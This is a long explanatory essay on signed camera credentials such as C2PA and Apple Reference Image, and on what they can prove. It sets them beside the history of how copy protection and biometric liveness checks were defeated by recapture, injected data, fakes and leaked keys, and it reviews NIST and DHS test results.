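# Authenticating Capture at the Sensor: What Copy Protection and Liveness Checks Predict for Camera Credentials

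## What a signed photograph can and cannot prove

A camera credential is a digitally signed record that a camera or phone attaches to a photograph when it takes one. The record describes the file's provenance, meaning what kind of device made it, when, and what edits followed. The main open standard for these records, called Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists Google's Pixel 10 and recent Nikon, Leica and Canon models among the devices that write them. In September 2026 Apple announced its own system, Apple Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro. These systems aim to help viewers tell a real capture from a generated or altered image, now that the two can look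 alike.

Two older technologies faced problems related to those of camera credentials. Copy protection was meant to stop people from copying films and music, but people got around it by recording the player's output. Liveness checks test whether a face or fingerprint comes from a living person at the sensor, and attackers have beaten them with fake faces and fingerprints and with false data. How far this history applies to cameras depends on what a signature on a photograph proves.

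A signature does not establish that a photograph is true, and supporters and critics of the C2PA standard agree on this. C2PA writes in its public explainer that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a critical security analysis of the standard, also distinguishes a file's history from the truthfulness of its content, and adds that promotional material for the technology has sometimes obscured this distinction.

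### One photograph, from scene to viewer

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, and 32 services ran late (1News, 2025). The bridge was sound. The rail minister, Lord Hendy, said in a parliamentary answer that Network Rail treats such an image like an unconfirmed phone call from the public and checks it against driver reports, CCTV and structural monitoring (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025).

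Suppose a similar picture arrives, this time of a bridge under floodwater, and this time with a valid camera credential. Four different histories could lie behind it:

- Someone stood on the bank and photographed the flood.
- Someone photographed a screen that showed an invented flood.
- Someone fed invented image data into the camera's electronics.
- Someone photographed a real flood years ago, and someone has now posted the picture with a caption that dates it to this morning.

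In the honest case, light from the bridge passes through the lens to the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells that turns light into numbers. To make a viewable picture from these numbers, software must work out the full colour at each point (demosaicing), correct the uneven shading from the lens, and usually do a good deal more. The device then writes the credential. In the worked example in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the camera assembles a manifest, a block of statements that includes details of the camera, a small thumbnail and a mathematical fingerprint of the photograph. It signs the manifest and embeds it in the JPEG file. The photographer publishes the file, perhaps through a picture desk and a social media platform. Finally, a validator, software that checks credentials, examines the file and shows the viewer a result.

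Apple (2026), in the technical description of Reference Image, objects that earlier systems sign only after processing, so false data can enter anywhere between the sensor and the signature. Signing at the sensor closes that gap, but the signature then covers the raw pixels rather than the developed image that people see. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), an analysis of Apple's design, expresses the relation between the two as J = Develop(R; C), where R is the raw pixels, C the published processing settings and J the developed image. A system that signs at the sensor therefore also needs some proof that J derives faithfully from R. Apple addresses this by developing the image on its own secured servers and signing the result there.

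### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string of bits. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines, says that with a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. If one pixel of the bridge changes, the hash changes too, and a forger cannot construct a different picture to fit the old hash.

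A hash alone can't protect a picture, because anyone who alters the picture can compute a new hash. The camera therefore adds a digital signature, computed over the manifest that contains the hash. To make the signature, it uses a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

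A public key does not by itself identify its owner, since a forger can generate a key pair in a moment. A certificate is a signed statement, from an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular camera or product. A higher authority may vouch for the certificate authority, and so on up to a key that the checking software is set to accept in advance. A trust list is a list of these keys. C2PA (2025) compares the arrangement to the one that web browsers use to check websites, though C2PA keeps its own trust list to control who may issue credentials.

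To check the photograph of the flooded bridge, a validator finds the manifest, confirms that the signature comes from a party whose certificate leads back to the trust list, and compares a new hash of the file with the hash in the manifest. C2PA's security guidance grades a file as "well-formed" if software can read it without errors, "valid" if the signature matches and the certificate is in date and unrevoked, and "trusted" if the certificate leads to a known starting point. The word "trusted" can mislead because it describes the certificate, whatever the picture shows.

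A trusted timestamp is a statement by an outside service that a file and its manifest existed at a given moment. It establishes the latest time the photograph could have been taken, but not the earliest. Apple's method establishes both. The phone fetches a signed time token every 15 minutes on average and embeds the last one it received before the capture, along with one it requests afterwards, so the capture must fall between the two.

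### The file, the sensor and the scene

Talk of "verified" photographs tends to run three questions together:

- **The file question:** have these bytes changed since signing?
- **The sensor question:** did this device's sensor produce these pixels?
- **The scene question:** was the sensor facing the thing that the picture seems to show?

A signature can answer the file question very reliably for the bytes it covers, but it may not cover the whole file. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the GPS location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, whose software leaves that field unprotected by the signature, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. They also found that an attacker can swap a C2PA timestamp undetected, and that the standard does not require validators to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. In the bridge example, a rail operator needs the place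 and time as much as the picture, and both could be wrong even if the pixels are exactly as the camera signed them.

A signature shows that something with access to the private key signed the data. It shows that the data came from the sensor only if nothing else could have sent data to the signer, which depends on the hardware and who controls it. Young and colleagues point out that the owner of an ordinary computer can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Chips can stop the owner from copying the key, but they do little to stop an unauthorised program from signing with it. Phones do better because Android and iOS can protect the signing program from the phone's owner and can provide cryptographic evidence (an attestation) of whether it is running unmodified. Young and colleagues think cameras that work offline can't produce high-confidence results unless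 the maker builds in secure hardware.

A signing key or secure chip cannot establish whether a camera photographed a real scene or a display. A sensor measures light, and light from a good display can closely match light from a riverbank. *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the camera and that any change to the finished file is detected. Even then, the attacker can still point the camera at a display and get a photograph with a genuine credential. *Scoop* tries to detect this attack by measuring depth, which provides additional evidence about the scene. The signature can protect that evidence but cannot replace it.

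Apple's marketing claim has the same limit. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, quotes the company's promise that viewers can verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". Taken literally, that promise holds even for a photograph of a television. Developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised this objection within days, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

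### What the signature establishes about the bridge

When an honest photographer presents a signed photograph of a flooded bridge, the file is unchanged, the sensor produced the pixels, and the sensor was facing a real flooded bridge. The validator's result supports at most the first two claims. The viewer needs other evidence for the third, such as a second photograph from another angle, a river gauge, or a person on site.

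A validator gives the same result for a photograph of a screen as for a photograph of a real scene. The file is unchanged since signing, and the sensor did produce the pixels. Even a flawless sensor signature would be correct, because the light did fall on that sensor in that pattern, although it came from a screen and not from the scene the photograph appears to show.

Whether a signature check detects injected data depends on where the signing happens. If the camera signs after processing and an attacker injects a picture of a flood before that point, the photograph passes even though the sensor never recorded a flood. The signature is genuine, the certificate traces back to the trust list, and the file is intact. If the sensor itself signs, data injected after the sensor lack its signature and fail the check, as long as the sensor's key and hardware have not been compromised.

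The old flood photograph differs from the other cases because everything in its credential may be true. Someone did photograph a flooded bridge with that camera. The false claim is in the caption, which is part of the social media post, not the signed file. If the caption were moved into the manifest, the signature would show who made the claim, but not whether it was true. A signed capture time of three winters ago, or a timestamp from that year, disproves "this morning" if the viewer gets to see it. A recent C2PA timestamp helps much less, because a signer can add one to an existing file later. Young and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an attacker edits the unsigned date on a photograph of a past disaster so that it looks current. They recommend that validators show only signed data. This is a sound remedy for an edited date, but it does not prevent someone from posting an unedited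 file with a false caption.

### Where each attack acts

Engineers name the attacks by the point at which they enter the chain.

Recapture means putting a screen, a print or a loudspeaker in front of the device and recording that instead of the original scene or sound. A presentation attack also happens in front of the sensor, but it targets a biometric system. The attacker presents a photograph, a mask or an artificial finger to pass as someone else. (The standards call the liveness check "presentation attack detection".) Liu and colleagues trace recapture back to these attacks, which began with printed photographs of faces and moved to screens as displays improved. They also explain that recapture barely mattered for ordinary pictures until recently, because someone who wanted to spread a fake picture of a flood could just post it. Recapture became worth the trouble once a signing camera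 could lend the fake some credibility.

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds in false data behind the sensor that appear to come from it. Biometric Update reports that in a biometric system, the data can enter anywhere between the sensor and the component that compares the sample with the stored reference. C2PA describes the camera version in its threat model, which states who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, and what the system promises. False data enter between the lens and the camera's processor, and the camera signs a fake.

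Key compromise targets the signing step. An attacker who obtains the private key, or can make the device use it, can sign a generated image of a flood without a bridge, screen or lens. The image then passes the file check and looks like a capture. C2PA assumes that attackers start without private keys but may try to get them. The remedy is revocation, which withdraws trust from the certificate, but it can begin only after someone has noticed the compromise.

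These attacks also differ in scale. Each recaptured picture has to be physically staged, which Liu and colleagues describe as affordable but slower than making digital fakes in bulk. A stolen key can sign any number of files until its revocation takes effect.

### Copy protection, liveness checks and camera credentials compared

| | Copy protection | Liveness check | Camera credential |
|---|---|---|---|
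| **What the system protects** | A film or recording, against copying | An account, door or border gate, against impostors | A viewer's belief about where a picture came from |
| **Who attacks** | The customer | The impostor | The photographer, or someone with a stolen key |
| **Who owns the device** | Usually the attacker | The operator of a door or gate; often the attacker, when the check runs on a phone | Usually the attacker |
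| **What counts as failure** | One good unprotected copy gets out | The system accepts a fake as a live person | A fake picture carries a credential that validators accept |

People disagree about the last entry for cameras. C2PA defines the attacker's goal as compromising the provenance data. Photographing a screen leaves those data intact, so it isn't a successful attack under that definition. Liu and colleagues count the same photograph as a successful attack because they ask whether the viewer is deceived. The table follows them because a rail operator who stops the trains over such a photograph has been deceived, even if its provenance data are intact.

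Copy protection also faces a different kind of attack, since it tries to stop people from recording a device's output, while liveness checks and camera credentials try to reject a false input. Copy protection suffered from the analog hole, which means that people can make an unprotected recording of anything they can see or hear. *Origin Lens* (2026), which presents a phone app for checking image provenance, applies the term to credentials and lists the hole as an open problem. When a manifest is missing, the app looks for watermarks and other secondary signs. That suits a screen capture that has lost its credential, much as a re-recording loses its copy protection. But a signing camera pointed at a screen produces a fake with a valid manifest.

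## How copy protection was defeated by re-recording and leaked keys

Studios encrypt the films they sell, and a player has to decrypt them for viewing. The customer therefore owns a machine that contains the decryption key and watches a screen that shows the film unprotected. Ordinary encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, but with copy protection the intended recipient is also a possible attacker.

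An attacker can get an unprotected copy of a film by recording the player's output (recapture) or by obtaining the player's keys and decrypting the film directly. Recapture usually loses some quality, but it requires no knowledge of the encryption, and stronger encryption does not prevent it. Extracting a key takes expertise, but it produces a perfect copy, and the same key decrypts every other disc that the player could play.

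### Attempts to close the analog hole

The best-known early defence against recapture came from a company called Macrovision in the 1980s. Some lines of an analog television signal never appear on the screen, and Macrovision added strong pulses to these lines on prerecorded video cassettes. Most televisions still showed the film normally. But a video recorder adjusts automatically to the strength of the incoming signal, and the pulses upset this adjustment, so the copy swung between bright and dark.

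Macrovision's method worked only on recorders with a circuit that its pulses disrupted. Other machines copied the tapes normally, and small firms sold boxes that cleaned up the signal. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 then required new VHS recorders to respond to the pulses. In 2005, Macrovision sued Sima, a maker of video processors, and won an injunction before the two companies settled. The protection also interfered with legal copying, because DVD recorders sometimes misidentified the unsteady signal of a worn home-video tape as Macrovision's pulses and blocked the recording.

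Record companies tried marking the sound itself with an audio watermark, an inaudible change to a recording that a detector can recognise. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry consortium, wanted players and recorders to check for watermarks and block any copying they marked as forbidden. In September 2000 it invited the public to attack six candidate technologies, four of them watermarks, and offered $10,000 for each one defeated.

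A team from Princeton, Rice and Xerox announced that it had defeated all four watermarks within the three weeks allowed, without significantly degrading the sound. Horns (2000) forwarded the announcement, *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*, to a cryptography mailing list. SDMI's director, Leonardo Chiariglione, instead said that three of the six technologies had apparently survived, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000). Contestants had beaten two others, though the judges could not reproduce one of those attacks on other music, and a vendor had withdrawn the sixth.

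SDMI counted only attacks that met its contest rules, and it no longer regarded the university team as entrants because the team had given up the prize money to keep the right to publish. The researchers instead asked whether pirates could defeat the marks after launch, which is a more useful test of the technology because pirates would not follow contest rules. Pirates would also have had an easier task than the contestants. SDMI gave contestants no description of the watermarks and no detector of their own, but anyone who bought an SDMI player would have a detector to experiment with at home. The team expected any improved version to fail too, because the protection would still run on a device belonging to the person it was supposed to restrain.

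The recording industry threatened the researchers under the DMCA, and they withdrew their paper from a conference. They then sued for the right to publish, and the industry promised not to take action against them. Craver, Wu and colleagues (2001) presented the work that August as *Reading Between the Lines*. A court dismissed the lawsuit in November, and the team decided not to appeal after government and industry assurances, according to *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), a press release from EFF, the digital-rights group that supported them. The SDMI consortium had already suspended its deliberations in May 2001 because its members could not agree on any combination of the technologies, the trade magazine TWICE reported. It then dropped the meeting planned for September, according to TWICE's *SDMI Indefinitely Postpones A Reevaluation Of Its Future*.

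For video, the industry also protected the path from the player to the display. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), an Intel design, encrypts the film as it travels along the cable, so a recorder plugged into the cable receives nothing it can use. Because analog sockets had no such encryption, the Blu-ray format let studios make players lower the resolution on them. Some later players had no analog sockets at all.

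These measures made it harder to record from a socket but didn't stop people from filming the screen. The Los Angeles Times' *Verimatrix gives studios another reason to offer movies earlier to homes* (2011) pointed out that anyone with a high-definition camcorder and a tripod could make a reasonably good copy at home, without the risk of filming in a cinema. In 2009, the studios' own trade association had suggested that teachers film a television screen to get classroom clips, as part of its argument against an exemption that would let them break DVD encryption.

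Congress considered a broader remedy in the Digital Transition Content Security Act, which Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced in December 2005. It would have required devices that convert analog video to digital form to detect copying marks and obey them. Edward Felten, the Princeton computer scientist who had led the SDMI team, called the bill a secret law, because anyone who wanted to read the specification for VEIL, a proprietary mark, had to pay $10,000 and promise not to discuss it. Gigi Sohn of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objected that the draft would force the redesign of lawful products such as DVD recorders. She also argued that the analog hole acted as a safety valve, because it let people make fair use of a film even when the law forbade them to break its encryption. The bill went to a subcommittee in 2006 and got no further. Even if it had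 passed, it would not have covered a camera filming a television, because it dealt with devices that take in a video signal and the camera records light from the screen.

### Cinavia, a recapture detector inside the player

Cinavia puts the check in the player rather than the recorder. Its maker, Verance, had also supplied one of the SDMI watermarks. Studios mix the Cinavia watermark into a film's soundtrack, where it survives re-encoding, moderate noise and re-recording from a loudspeaker with a microphone. Cinema and home releases carry different marks. If a home Blu-ray player detects the cinema mark, it stops playback, because no legitimate home copy carries that mark. If it detects the home-release mark on a file without the disc's encryption, it treats the file as an unauthorised copy and mutes the sound. Samsung (2020) gives its customers the example of a camcorder recording burned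 to a disc, which will not play because the soundtrack still contains the mark.

The detector worked in Ganesh's tests (*Cinavia DRM*, 2012). A PlayStation 3 muted copies of two Blu-ray films, one within a minute and the other after more than twenty. It stopped a noisy cinema recording of *The Wolfman* within seconds. Sony Pictures' technology chief had called the watermark the most effective technical means available against camcorder piracy (Widescreen Review, 2007).

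Cinavia was weak because only some players checked for it. The Blu-ray licence required the detector in models submitted for certification after 1 February 2012, but a computer or a $40 media player did not need that licence. Ganesh argued that people who downloaded pirated films already used those devices, so the detector would mainly catch buyers who did not know their disc was counterfeit. For years, removing the watermark damaged the sound, until a company released software that removed it without noticeable loss, as TechSpot's *Clever anti-piracy tech Cinavia finally gets beaten* reported.

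The evidence that Cinavia helped film sales comes from its maker, Verance. Its product page, *Cinavia*, claims that the detector is in more than 300 million devices and has produced over 10% in additional sales. Digital Cinema Report describes an economic study that compared marked and unmarked films in countries and years where many homes had detectors. The study found the largest effect for films marked in both their cinema and home versions. Verance's technology chief called the method rigorous, but studios choose which films to mark and may choose those they expect to sell best. The sales figure would be more credible if someone without a stake in Cinavia had reproduced it.

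### Leaked keys

DVDs used the Content Scramble System (CSS), whose keys were only 40 bits long. In 1999 programmers released software that decrypted DVDs on an ordinary computer. The industry could not change the encryption without making existing players useless, so film studios sued the publisher of *2600*, a hacker magazine that had posted the code. A federal judge ordered the magazine to remove it, and the case was in the news in May 2001, when *Sound and Fury* (Fixmer, 2001) discussed copy protection. An appeals court upheld the order that November. In Norway, however, the courts acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, the teenager charged over the program.

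The designers of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), used on HD DVD and Blu-ray, expected some keys to leak. They used 128-bit keys and added a way to revoke leaked ones. An approved player combines its device keys with a block of data on the disc to compute the next key in a chain that ends in decrypting the film. When a player's keys leak, publishers change the block on new discs so that those keys no longer work on them. The leaked keys still work on discs already sold, because the block on those discs can't be changed.

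Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) describes the first real trial of AACS, in the spring of 2007. A player key had appeared on the internet about three months earlier. The licensing agreement gave manufacturers ninety days to update their products before publishers could block a key. The first discs to block the leaked keys were due on sale in late May, and customers who got them early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. Before the release date, an Antiguan company updated its software to copy the new discs. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it in reserve until publishers blocked the others.

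The licensing authority could identify the new key and block it too, but only after another ninety days. Princeton CITP estimated that even with a shorter notice period, pressing and shipping discs would take at least several weeks. Attackers could collect several keys in advance and use them one at a time. Revocation therefore worked as designed but was too slow to keep up with attackers, a risk that camera makers also face when they revoke certificates. The authority's legal demands also failed. When it told websites to remove one of the leaked keys that spring, users reposted it in enormous numbers.

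Revocation also affected customers who had done nothing wrong. Ganesh reported in 2012 that almost every new Blu-ray disc needed a player with the latest software. Manufacturers could share device keys across a product line, which made it hard to identify the compromised machine. The authority rarely revoked keys. By then AACS had reached version 30, and studios were adding other protections. One of these, BD+, put a small program on the disc. In a common version, parts of the film were garbled and the program repaired them during playback, so someone who removed only the AACS encryption got a damaged picture. Studios could change the program with every release, which let them respond faster than they could with AACS alone.

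HDCP's failure was more fundamental, because the leak exposed the master key from which every device's own keys derive. Someone published it in September 2010, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine. Revoking keys can't fix such a leak, because anyone with the master key can generate new device keys as fast as the owners block old ones. Cryptographers had warned of this weakness in 2001. Intel threatened to sue anyone who used the key and said that a practical attack would require building a chip. The lasting fix was a newer version of HDCP with different cryptography, which equipment makers later adopted for 4K video. The leak probably affected film piracy less than it might have, because copiers could already decrypt the discs themselves.

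### The darknet argument of 2002

Four Microsoft engineers (Biddle, England and two colleagues) had predicted much of this in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* in November 2002. They used "darknet", which now usually means hidden websites, for all the ways people share files, from internet networks to discs passed between friends. They argued from three assumptions.

The first assumption is that some fraction of users will always have a copyable version of any widely distributed work. An expert may break the protection, or the work may leak before it is protected. The assumption applies to works that go to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, not to military or business secrets, which few people hold. The number of customers matters. Suppose ten million people buy a film and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unprotected copy. On average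 ten copies get out, and if the buyers act independently, the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000.

The second assumption is that users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them. The third is that fast connections link those users. Together, these assumptions explain why one copy is enough to supply everyone. The copy has no protection left, so each person who downloads it can pass it on, and someone who could never break the encryption only needs to find the file. Better protection may delay the first copy, but it has little effect on how the work spreads afterwards.

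Methods for breaking copy protection can spread the same way films do. Biddle and colleagues called a system weak in this respect if what people learn from breaking one player lets them break all the others. Their example was CSS, whose decryption code spread across websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts. Giving every player different keys helps limit this spread, but it cannot recall a film that has already leaked.

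They expected watermark detectors to fail as well. A player with a detector is less useful to its owner than one without, so they thought detectors were unlikely to spread unless the law required them. Every detector would also need to contain a secret, usually the same one as the others, and someone would eventually extract it. They predicted that detector hardware would be ineffective within days of deployment.

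Princeton CITP's *DarkNet* (2002) remarked that independent experts had agreed on these points for years, and that the engineers' paper drew attention largely because its authors worked for Microsoft, which had favoured copy protection. The engineers acknowledged that even weak copy protection can be highly effective if people share files only within small, isolated groups, because a leaked copy does not travel far. They thought that slow connections and the lack of a good search tool could have a similar effect. Lawsuits had already exploited file sharing's dependence on search. Napster, the first big music-sharing service, relied on a central index and collapsed once courts ordered the company to police it.

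### How the prediction fared

The first assumption has held up well. At the end of 2006, EFF cited the break of AACS as new evidence for it. A larger case came in December 2025, when the pirate library Anna's Archive announced that it had copied about 86 million songs, a large part of Spotify's catalogue. Spotify confirmed that a third party had bypassed its copy protection to access some of its audio files, and the company and the major record labels went to court.

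The engineers' predictions about watermarks were less accurate. Cinavia spread to hundreds of millions of devices through a private licence rather than a law, and lasted for years. Pirates could still avoid it by using a player without a detector, which is close to the engineers' claim that customers would prefer such devices.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" advised sellers to compete with piracy on convenience and price, since extra security makes a legal product less attractive. Music shops came to agree, and EFF called 2008 the year that online music became free of copy protection. Subscription services then brought protection back in a form that most customers hardly notice. Spotify had about 280 million paying subscribers in late 2025, even though the same songs had long been available elsewhere without paying. The paper's second assumption is that people will copy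 something if doing so is both possible and interesting, and a cheap, convenient service makes copying less interesting.

Copy protection had successes even when it failed to keep works off the internet. The 2002 paper said existing systems typically protected content for months to years, though little of that content was in demand. It also described CSS-protected DVDs as a success beyond the industry's wildest expectations. A film earns much of its money early, so even a short delay in copying can be valuable. At a 2011 industry event that Ganesh describes, panellists compared copy protection to locking a car. A thief with the right equipment can still take it, but most people will not try. Streaming services already applied this reasoning by reserving high-definition video for devices with stronger protection.

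The law gave even weak protection some force. A lawful DVD player needed a CSS licence, so the industry could set conditions for manufacturers long after the encryption had failed. But the law's reach was limited. In the *2600* case, the court's order bound the magazine, while copies of the code stayed online elsewhere.

Studios also turned to marks that identify the source of a leak, though these marks don't prevent anyone from recording a screen. StreamMark, a system described in the Los Angeles Times, puts a different invisible mark in the film for each household. Its maker said it could read the mark even in a poor camcorder copy and trace the copy to the home where it was recorded. Biddle and colleagues thought such marks more practical than detectors in players, because the secret stays with the publisher rather than in customers' devices. But they warned that someone could damage the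 marks by combining several differently marked copies, and that a statistical match might not persuade a court.

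## How liveness checks were defeated by fakes and injected video

A liveness check, much like Cinavia, has to recognise a copy when someone plays it back. Studios made this easier for Cinavia by putting a mark in the soundtrack, but nobody can put one in a face or a finger. A liveness check instead relies on physical differences between a living person and a fake, such as the flatness of a photograph. Attackers have learned to reduce those differences, and when the check runs on their own phone or laptop, they can also bypass the sensor and send the system false video.

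### From capture to decision

To open a bank account from home, an applicant may have to photograph an identity document and then take a selfie. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into three parts: validating the document, comparing the selfie with the portrait on it, and checking liveness. The face comparison can't replace the liveness check, because a good photograph of the right person should match.

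Liveness-check software takes a still picture, a few seconds of video or an image from a fingerprint reader and measures cues that help distinguish a living person from a fake. Paper, screens and artificial skin differ from living skin in texture and in how they reflect light. When a real head turns, the nose and ears shift against each other, while a flat photograph moves as one piece. An app may ask the user to blink or look to one side, which a photograph cannot do. Some phones also have hardware that measures depth or lights the face with infrared. Engineers call a check passive if it only analyses the images it receives, and active if the user has to do something.

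The software turns the cues into a score. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a large NIST test, required each program to report a number from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack). The operator sets a threshold, and the system treats any sample that reaches it as an attack. It may then refuse the user, ask for another try or pass the case to staff. NIST also counted any image that the software failed to process as a suspected attack, even if it was an honest applicant's selfie.

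### The two error rates

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, defines two main error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine samples that it rejects as attacks. If a higher score means more suspicion and T is the threshold, then:

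APCER(T) = attacks scoring below T ÷ all attacks

BPCER(T) = genuine samples scoring T or above ÷ all genuine samples

On a scale from 0 to 100, ten attacks might score 28, 45, 57, 63, 70, 76, 82, 88, 93 and 97, and ten genuine users might score 4, 9, 11, 15, 18, 22, 30, 34, 41 and 66.

| Threshold | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
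| 50 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 70 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

No threshold gets both rates to zero, because the best fake looks less suspicious than four of the real people. Only a detector that pushes the two sets of scores further apart can lower both rates at once. As examples, Ngan and colleagues give a strict threshold for a bank account and a lenient one for an automated border gate, where nearly everyone is honest and queues are disruptive.

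Under the standard, testers calculate APCER separately for each type of fake, because an average across types can hide a complete failure on one of them. A detector that catches all 900 photographs in a test and misses all 100 masks has an average error of only 10%, even though it accepts every mask.

When attacks are rare, most of a liveness check's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts, 100 of them with fakes, and the check misses 7% of attacks and rejects 1% of genuine applicants. It catches 93 fakes and rejects 999 genuine applicants, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

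A third rate, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), measures the whole system. It is the share of attacks that pass both the liveness check and the comparison with the person being impersonated. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require this rate to be below 7% when an organisation collects and compares biometrics remotely.

### Early fakes: fingers, photographs and masks

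In 2002, Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues at Yokohama National University published an influential test of eleven commercial fingerprint readers. They made artificial fingers, some molded directly from volunteers' fingers and others copied from a print left on a surface, and presented them repeatedly to each reader. All eleven accepted the direct copies, at rates between 68% and 100%. Acceptance rates for the copies made from a left-behind print were almost as high, at 67% or more. The readers had matched the ridges correctly, but most of them did not examine anything else.

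Eleven years later the same weakness turned up in a mass-market phone. Apple began selling the iPhone 5s, with its Touch ID fingerprint reader, on 20 September 2013. Within two days the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, announced that it had unlocked one with a fake finger made from a print the owner had left behind. The demonstration showed that the attack was possible but gave no success rate. Marc Rogers, a security researcher who repeated the attack, still recommended Touch ID because many people had used no lock at all and a casual thief was unlikely to go to such trouble. The phone also required the passcode after five failed fingerprint attempts.

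Face recognition was more vulnerable from the start, because most people's photographs are easy to find. In 2009 researchers from Hanoi showed that photographs could unlock laptops from Lenovo, Asus and Toshiba. Google's Face Unlock, introduced with Android 4.0 in 2011, accepted a picture displayed on another phone. Google had warned users that the feature was less secure than a PIN. The next version of Android asked the user to blink, but the request was predictable, and people soon got past it with edited pictures.

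Apple's Face ID, released in 2017, projected a pattern of infrared dots onto the face and measured its shape, so an ordinary photograph no longer worked. That November the Vietnamese security company Bkav released a video of a mask unlocking an iPhone X. Critics questioned how Bkav had set up the phone, because Face ID updates its record of the owner's face when someone enters the passcode after a near miss, and a tester could accidentally teach it to accept a mask. Bkav denied having done this and released a second video. *Wired* had already hired professional mask-makers and failed to fool the phone. Bkav's videos suggest that a mask could work under some conditions, but they are one company's own demonstrations and do not show how often it would work.

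### What large tests found

In early 2023 NIST tested 82 face liveness programs from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. The test covered only passive software, without depth sensors, prompts or injected video. All the attack types were publicly known, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST named the types that several developers detected well and kept the rest secret. The table gives the share of impersonation attacks that the best and tenth-best programs missed on still pictures, with each program set to reject 1% of genuine images.

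| Type of attack | Missed by the best program | Missed by the tenth-best |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or tablet, edges visible | 0% | 0.8% |
| Photograph or tablet, edges cropped out | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible whole-head mask | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 59% |

These are the best of 82 programs. To let through only 1% of type 4 attacks, a program would have had to reject at least 20% of genuine images. Many programs did better with video than with a single frame. Adding up the scores of four of the more accurate programs gave better results than the best single program on every type of impersonation attack, which suggests that the four made different mistakes.

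The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested six active and fifteen passive commercial systems in a round with 661 volunteers, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Two active and two passive systems caught every attack, but fewer systems met the department's target as the fakes became more sophisticated. The active systems also rejected 3.5% to 58.6% of genuine attempts, so none met the target of less than 3%, and their checks took people 22 to 40 seconds.

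The department's later round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, tested six active and twelve passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the twelve passive systems worked acceptably for genuine users, but only one met the threshold for stopping attacks. Three of the six active systems met it. The successful passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected under 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. Paravision's product chief said passive checks were no longer the weaker option, a claim supported by the company's own result but not by those of the other eleven passive systems.

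The company Aware entered an active system, which blocked every attack in the department's classes A and B, and a passive system, which blocked every attack in class C, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. A product's results against one class of fake are therefore a poor guide to its results against another.

Howard and colleagues measured how often passive liveness systems reject genuine users outside a well-lit laboratory. They photographed 634 volunteers with three models of phone and tested the pictures on nine commercial systems. The makers had set each system to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office light, seven of the nine kept rejections below 3% on all three phones. Only four stayed below 3% when volunteers took their own pictures through an app, and only one did in dim light. Another system, which had rejected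 nobody in office light, rejected 66% of users on one of the phones in dim light.

Across all nine systems, dim light multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by about four, and the app roughly doubled them. In the statistical model, a system that wrongly rejected 1.4% of people in office light would reject 2.8% with the app and 5.4% in dim light. The app sessions also had warmer, more frontal light, so automation may not explain the whole difference. The study included no attacks, but an operator who gets many complaints from people in dark rooms will be tempted to relax the threshold, which lets more attacks through.

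### Fakes that the detector has not seen

Most detectors learn from examples, and what they learn may be specific to those examples. In NIST's tests with photograph attacks, the programs did well when the picture showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. When NIST cropped the same pictures to remove these, errors rose for every program, in some cases steeply. The face and the copying process were the same, so the programs must have been relying partly on the surroundings.

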